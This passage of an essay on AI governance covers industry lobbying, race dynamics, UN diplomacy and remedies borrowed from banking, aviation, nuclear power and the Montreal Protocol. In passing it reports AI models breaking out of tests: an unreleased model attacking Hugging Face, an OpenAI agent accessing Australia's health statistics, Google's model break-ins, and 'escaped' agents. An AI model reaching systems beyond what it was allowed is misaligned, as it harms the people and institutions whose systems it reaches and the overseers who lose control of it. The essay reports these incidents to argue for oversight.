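A company may privately seek weaker regulation than it publicly calls for. In 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly called for government power to block dangerous models. A few months later, in October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

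Figures for lobbying spending don't show how much the lobbying changed policy. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it, but he gave other reasons. The proposed ban on state AI laws had powerful supporters in the industry and still lost by 98 votes in the Senate. Lobbying seems more effective at weakening or delaying a law than at stopping voters and politicians from wanting one. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act all ended up weaker or later than their sponsors first intended.

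The fourth cause is fear of losing to a rival. The stated aim of Trump's order against state laws was to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race", according to the law firm DWT (2025). In Europe, the same fear is expressed as concern about competitiveness. California's politicians worry about losing companies to other states, and Arizona's had the same worry when they welcomed Uber. The fear persists even when officials restrict AI. Stratfor warned that Trump's limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models.

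But Washington had a choice despite its fear of China. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well AI could find and exploit security flaws, the administration forced an American company to withdraw its best models for almost three weeks. Officials evidently could put security ahead of speed once they saw a threat to their own systems, although many of them had treated the same trade-off as unacceptable in 2025.

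### Decisions that others made differently

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the clearest case in which one person's decision mattered. California's legislature had passed the bill despite the same lobbying and fear of losing companies. A governor with different views could have signed it, and developers would have faced outside audits from 2026. Several of the bill's duties would have applied before training began, so they would have covered unreleased models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether those duties would have prevented the attack, whose damage was far below the bill's threshold for critical harm.

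Hochul's conduct makes the difference look smaller. She and Newsom both faced strong bills from their legislatures and ended up with laws mainly about transparency. But their decisions were not independent, because they had similar interests as Democrats in states with large technology and finance industries, and Hochul could copy the compromise Newsom had already signed.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order was also an individual choice, since no court or company required it. His Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris, had helped promote the order as vice president and would almost certainly have kept it, so the replacement test suggests that Trump was responsible for the revocation.

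It is hard to say how much safety the country lost. Biden's executive order made companies report on their models but gave the government no general power to stop a release. By the summer of 2026, Trump's administration had exercised more control over individual models than Biden's had, though without published rules. Trump's policy changed while he was in office, which suggests that new dangers influenced it more than his original beliefs did.

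The new system may make individual officials more important, because a secret framework removes the kind of constraint that seemed to limit leaders' influence in Jones and Olken's study. A law like the MONITOR Act would give the government similar control over releases, but companies could read the conditions and challenge decisions that broke them.

The EU has done better than the United States in one respect, by making binding rules that survived intense lobbying and a political shift in favour of industry. The EU has few frontier developers, so strict rules mostly burden foreign companies, and this may explain the difference more than better leadership does. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses when they threatened European manufacturers.

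### From Paris to the Security Council

No single government can regulate developers everywhere, so governments may still fail to coordinate even if each improves its own laws. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

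The American position on AI at the United Nations changed greatly with the president. In December 2024 the Biden administration chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, thanked it on Britain's behalf for its leadership, including on the first General Assembly resolution about AI. Nine months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. The country's interests had changed little in that time, so the difference is good evidence that American diplomacy, at least, depends on who is in government.

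Supporters of cooperation continued their efforts without American leadership. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the Stimson Center described as an attempt to work out how the Security Council could respond. The next AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, produced another voluntary declaration, this time with American support.

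The break-ins made the subject more urgent. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed his country's health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

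Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Dario Amodei warned that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Yoshua Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, called the AI race "the product of choices" and asked states to license frontier AI, require liability insurance and agree on what counts as an incident.

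Governments did not agree on a response. Kratsios said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report from China's Xinhua news agency, describes the other positions. France wanted common rules and a global system to govern AI. China called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. Britain said people would benefit from AI only if it was properly regulated. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and governments to hold talks by consensus.

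China's speeches in favor of international rules commit it to little while the United States blocks those rules, so they are weak evidence of what China would accept. The American refusal also helps governments that would have objected later, because they do not have to object themselves. Even if the United States changed its position, the consensus rule that Russia insists on would give every participant a veto.

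The two leading AI powers did make a small agreement that week. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed after a summit in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two sides could not agree on a name for the technology. The White House statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese version uses AI. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

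If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argued, even a modest exchange of information could help. An incident channel lets each country explain an escaped agent before the other mistakes it for an attack. It does not let either see whether the other is training a more dangerous model. Neither government's statement defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

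## Remedies aimed at persons and remedies aimed at rules

Each explanation of a governance failure suggests a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can leave the cause in place. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing addresses failed coordination, while the lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon over Grok address one company's misconduct.

| Explanation | Remedy it suggests | How the remedy fails if the explanation is wrong |
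|---|---|---|
| Faulty person | Dismiss, fine or prosecute the person | The successor faces the same pressures and makes the same mistake |
| Faulty company | Sue, fine or restrict the company | Competitors continue the practice and may take its customers |
| Faulty government | Vote it out or press it to change course | The next government has the same gaps in its knowledge and hears from the same lobbyists |
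| Faulty incentives | Regulate, tax or impose liability on the whole industry | Careful companies pay to comply while a reckless one looks for gaps in the rules |
| Failed coordination | Agree on common limits, with inspections and penalties | Talks take years, and a company or country that could have acted alone has an excuse to wait |

Frontier AI is too new to show how most of these remedies work over time, but banks, airlines, nuclear power plants and chemical manufacturers have decades of experience with similar ones.

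### Personal liability in British banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators faced Thompson's problem of many hands. They struggled to punish senior bankers, who could say that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them. A parliamentary commission called this an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality*.

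Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime. According to the FCA, one of the two regulators that enforce it, the regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to the rest of the financial industry. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas he or she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but abandoned the idea in 2016.

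In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which broke down and locked many customers out. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the main supplier was ready.

Such cases are rare. WilmerHale's *The SMCR Five Years On* (2021) found little evidence that regulators had used the regime to punish people. Statistics that Herbert Smith Freehills later obtained also raised doubts about whether they had. But the threat of penalties can deter people even when few are imposed, so the number of fines is a poor measure of whether bankers became more careful.

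The regulators' own reviews were more positive. The FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 banking firms in 2019 for its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* and found that senior managers had become clear about what they were accountable for. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on a survey of a larger sample of firms. In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid notes that about 95% of 120 firms reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, but that the sample covered less than a tenth of the industry. Firms also have a reason to tell their regulator that its policy works, and neither review compared firms under the regime with similar firms outside it.

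Better evidence that personal liability changes behaviour comes from nineteenth-century New England, where a banker could lose household wealth if his bank failed. New state laws protected the property a wife brought into a marriage, but only for couples who married after the laws changed. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks whose managers had married before the change with banks whose managers had married after it. Banks run by the later-married, better-protected managers borrowed more, were more likely to break lending rules and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Both groups worked in the same industry at the same time, so the difference is hard to attribute to competition. The study does not show that the much smaller fines in Britain have a similar effect.

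A law could make an executive at each frontier developer personally responsible for specific duties, such as isolating dangerous tests or making sure that alarms reach someone who can stop a test. At OpenAI in June 2026, that executive would have had a strong reason to find out why the on-call staff had let the evaluation continue. But banking regulators can judge "reasonable steps" against long-established practice, whereas AI companies are still working out how to contain their models. British regulators must also approve senior bankers before they start work, and no agency has that power over AI executives. A ban from the industry would matter a great deal to the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, who would hardly notice a fine the size of Abarca's.

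Britain is now lightening its regime. In *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, ministers repeated an ambition to halve its burden on firms while keeping individual accountability "robust".

### Confidential reporting in American aviation

Punishment can also make people hide mistakes, as Cruise's managers did after their robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. American aviation has tried to solve this problem since the 1970s. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) recounts how TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain earlier. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

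The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics who make or see a mistake can report it to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details, look for hazards and send out warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident.

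People evidently trust the system. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* gives a total of more than 2 million reports, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes growth from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. The number of lives this has saved is much harder to estimate. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but after the 1974 crash the FAA also required large airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and engines, training and weather forecasts improved.

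A report helps only if somebody acts on it. In November 2018, shortly after the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, an airline captain complained through the reporting system that the aircraft's flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient". The FAA let the aircraft keep flying until a second crash in March 2019, which killed 157 people. The captain's complaint may not have been specific enough to prevent that crash, but the episode resembles what happened at OpenAI, where staff collected warnings and failed to use them.

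*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on AI risk about 27 possible measures. Reporting incidents and sharing security information was among the three they favoured most, along with risk assessments and independent audits before release. The survey collected opinions about what would work and did not test the measures.

The AI industry has also failed to share a warning promptly. Google did not confirm its model's May 2026 break-ins until September. A confidential system could have alerted other developers within days to check their own tests, without naming Google.

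Aviation's incident-reporting system would need some changes to suit AI. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, and the regulator can protect them from that. An AI researcher who reports a colleague's test has more to fear from an employer that considers the incident a trade secret, and so would need protection from the company, such as the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas an AI developer may impose most of the harm on strangers, so full immunity would be too generous for the developer. A government could still copy the FAA's distinction by protecting prompt reports of near misses while leaving actual break-ins open to lawsuits like California's.

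### Inspection by competitors in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Electricity companies founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and the industry's mutual insurer can charge higher premiums for plants with poor grades.

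According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the companies accepted this because they recognised that each one's actions affected all the others. A second meltdown anywhere in the country might have turned the public against every reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees accordingly called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. This improvement cannot be attributed to INPO alone, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and every plant in the country was subject to both INPO's oversight and the NRC's rules.

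The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania better shows what peer inspection can do on its own. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top executives left the following year. Peer criticism had much more effect once the regulator had shown it would shut a plant down.

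The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can both miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years while both organisations inspected the plant. Their relationship is close enough that members of Congress requested an audit of it, GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They still work together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an account of American nuclear safety for other governments.

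Like nuclear plant operators, AI developers have a stake in each other's safety to some extent, since a catastrophe at one could lead to a ban on all. But when the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most had local monopolies and could show their plants to one another without losing customers. An inspector from Google at OpenAI would see valuable secrets, and the two companies would need to worry about antitrust law. Embedded evaluators from outside the industry would avoid some of these problems.

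Competition does not necessarily ruin such a system. Around 2000, many American reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety did not get worse at these plants and improved on some measures. However, a reactor earns money only while it runs, and accidents and faults shut it down. Profit and safety are less closely aligned at an AI company that can release a model sooner by testing it less.

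### The Montreal Protocol

Peer inspection works when companies want their industry to survive, but it cannot stop a foreign competitor that refuses to take part. The best example of a treaty that dealt with this problem is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Each country gained from using CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, while the damage spread across the world.

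The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. Members also agreed to ban trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. Rich members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals. The trade ban and the fund changed the payoffs, which is the remedy for a prisoner's dilemma.

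Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the world has cut its use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals by about 99%. In 2022 the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers then used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

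The Montreal Protocol had unusual advantages. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases, which are much more expensive to give up than CFCs, and it had no trade restrictions comparable to Montreal's. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Countries evidently accept and keep to binding limits only when compliance costs little or the penalties are strong.

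Stopping the development of more powerful AI would probably mean giving up commercial and military advantages that no safe substitute offers. Violations would also be harder to detect than under the Montreal Protocol. The gases it bans drift across borders, where any government can measure them, but outsiders can't tell from a data centre's electricity use whether it is training a dangerous model. But only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so countries that agreed on limits could deny chips to those that refused. A treaty could also begin with modest limits, as the Montreal Protocol did, and become stricter once members trusted the inspections.

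### Does the framing change which remedies people support?

The public's choice of remedy may depend partly on how a problem is described. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) contrasted an individual frame with a systemic one. In the individual frame, people eat badly or waste energy because of their own weaknesses, so governments should help them choose better. In the systemic frame, the rules, prices and institutions around them are at fault. Both had spent years designing individual remedies, including "nudges", which steer people without forbidding anything or changing prices much.

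Chater and Loewenstein gave two reasons for changing their minds. The first was that nudges had turned out to be weak. Academic journals had reported an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, but DellaVigna and Linos found an average of 1.4 points across all 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people. Chater and Loewenstein also feared that individual remedies were drawing support away from systemic ones, and that companies promoted individual remedies for this reason.

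When Loewenstein made an earlier version of this argument, the economist Richard Thaler, who helped to develop nudges, complained that nobody had supplied evidence. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* describes how this complaint led Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein to run six experiments, which they published in 2019. They asked people whether they would support a carbon tax. Some participants learned of a nudge that would sign households up for renewable energy unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available, even in an experiment with people involved in making policy. Mother Jones' *Support for Climate Change Policies Is a Mile Wide* (2019) noted that the nudge reduced support even among participants who knew that the tax worked better.

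According to Carnegie Mellon University, the effect disappeared when the experimenters told participants how little the nudge would achieve, and participants still supported the nudge. The problem therefore seems to be false hope rather than a fixed preference for blaming individuals, and honest information can correct it.

Other studies also suggest such an effect, though a modest one. Werfel (2017) found that Japanese households randomly assigned to list their energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax. Maki and colleagues (2019) combined many studies and found that green behaviour slightly reduced support for environmental policies. In *Costly Distractions* (2023), Hagmann, Liao, Chater and Loewenstein reported two further experiments with 1,800 participants. People who read about policies aimed at individual behaviour were more likely to hold individuals responsible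 for solving the problem than people who read about taxes and mandates. This result usefully extends the evidence, but three of the paper's four authors had already argued for the idea.

Cass Sunstein, Thaler's co-author on *Nudge*, objected that governments can and often do use nudges and taxes together. An effect on survey answers may also disappear in a real political debate, where opponents quickly point out a weak policy's limits. Chater and Loewenstein themselves accept that systemic policies are not inherently better and that many fail or backfire.

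All these experiments concern consumers, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, where the person at fault may be a chief executive with far more power than a household. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports more relevant experiments, in which voters, activists and government officials read about companies that had voluntarily promised to reduce pollution. Modest promises made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

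Most of the leading developers made a promise of this kind in the Seoul commitments. If people respond to AI companies as they did to polluters, the commitments may have reduced demand for binding rules, even though several signatories later failed to publish safety reports on time. Nobody has tested this directly. The carbon tax experiments suggest an inexpensive precaution, which is to publish each company's record of keeping its promises whenever governments announce new ones.

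### Whom experts hold responsible

AI risk specialists mostly do not blame users or an impersonal system. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The 24 risks in the study included "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases, and "governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI.

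Participants rated how responsible seven types of actor were for addressing each risk. For nearly all 24 risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant "primarily responsible". Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks, while members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3.

The experts explained some of their reasoning in written comments. On competitive dynamics, one thought that developers could make the race less intense with "a little bit of coordination", for example by founding a mutual insurance company and policing each other through it, much as INPO's members do. On governance failure, one expert wrote that governing bodies are responsible for such a failure, not victims of it. Another thought that AI companies deserve far more of the responsibility if they lobby against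 regulation.

The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. The experts may therefore think the race is easier to slow than the competitors claim, though Saeri and colleagues cautioned that a high initial estimate also has more room to fall.

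The ratings are better evidence of who should act than of who caused the problem. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a government could score highly just because it has the power to help. The experts also answered only about fields they said they knew (155 claimed expertise in governance failure, but only 68 in competitive dynamics), and people who choose to study a danger tend to worry about it more than others.

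In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes one of the researchers calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Saeri and colleagues warned that these dynamics could weaken both groups the experts hold most responsible, because companies under pressure to race also have a reason to press governments for weaker rules. They concluded that voluntary action by developers is not enough, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their summary for general readers, calls for enforceable rules.

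### Accountability sinks

Sharing responsibility among many actors can mean that nobody accepts it. Saeri and colleagues call this an "accountability sink", a term they take from Dan Davies. His book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes a more specific mechanism, in which an organisation hands a decision over to a rule or procedure. The employee who deals with the public cannot change the result, and the managers who wrote the rule never hear the complaints. For example, an airline passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate attendant, who did not choose the policy and cannot depart from it.

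Davies gives the example of 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right papers. The Dutch government ordered the airline KLM to destroy them, and KLM staff put them through a shredder. Everyone involved could point to an instruction, just as officials in the Dutch childcare scandal could point to the law and the courts.

Systemic explanations can themselves become accountability sinks, which is a serious objection to them. If the AI race is blamed for the danger, a chief executive can express regret about the race and keep taking part in it. New rules may not help, because a company that has published a safety framework and completed every form can say after a disaster that it complied. Davies is less interested in punishing individuals than in restoring the connection through which news of the harm reaches someone with the power to change the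 rule. Nancy Leveson's model of feedback between levels implies much the same remedy.

A rule can assign a duty to a named person, which is the best reply to the objection. The Senior Managers Regime does this in advance, so regulators do not have to work out who was in charge after a failure. The remedy is systemic because it applies to whoever holds the post, but it still makes an individual answerable for a failure. With a similar rule, the Dutch inquiry could have identified who had to answer for the harshest reading of the childcare law. AI regulation has moved only slightly in this direction. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should allocate responsibility for severe risks among their managers and staff, but the code does not make anyone personally liable.

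Assigning safety duties to named people has limits, because no executive can answer for a race between countries and a company can give the duty to someone too junior to carry it out. When an Uber test car crashed in Tempe in 2018, the person responsible for preventing a crash was its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had no say over the decisions to disable the automatic emergency braking and to put her in the car alone. A rule that makes someone responsible for a dangerous test should therefore require that person to control the test's budget and schedule and to be able to stop it without asking permission.
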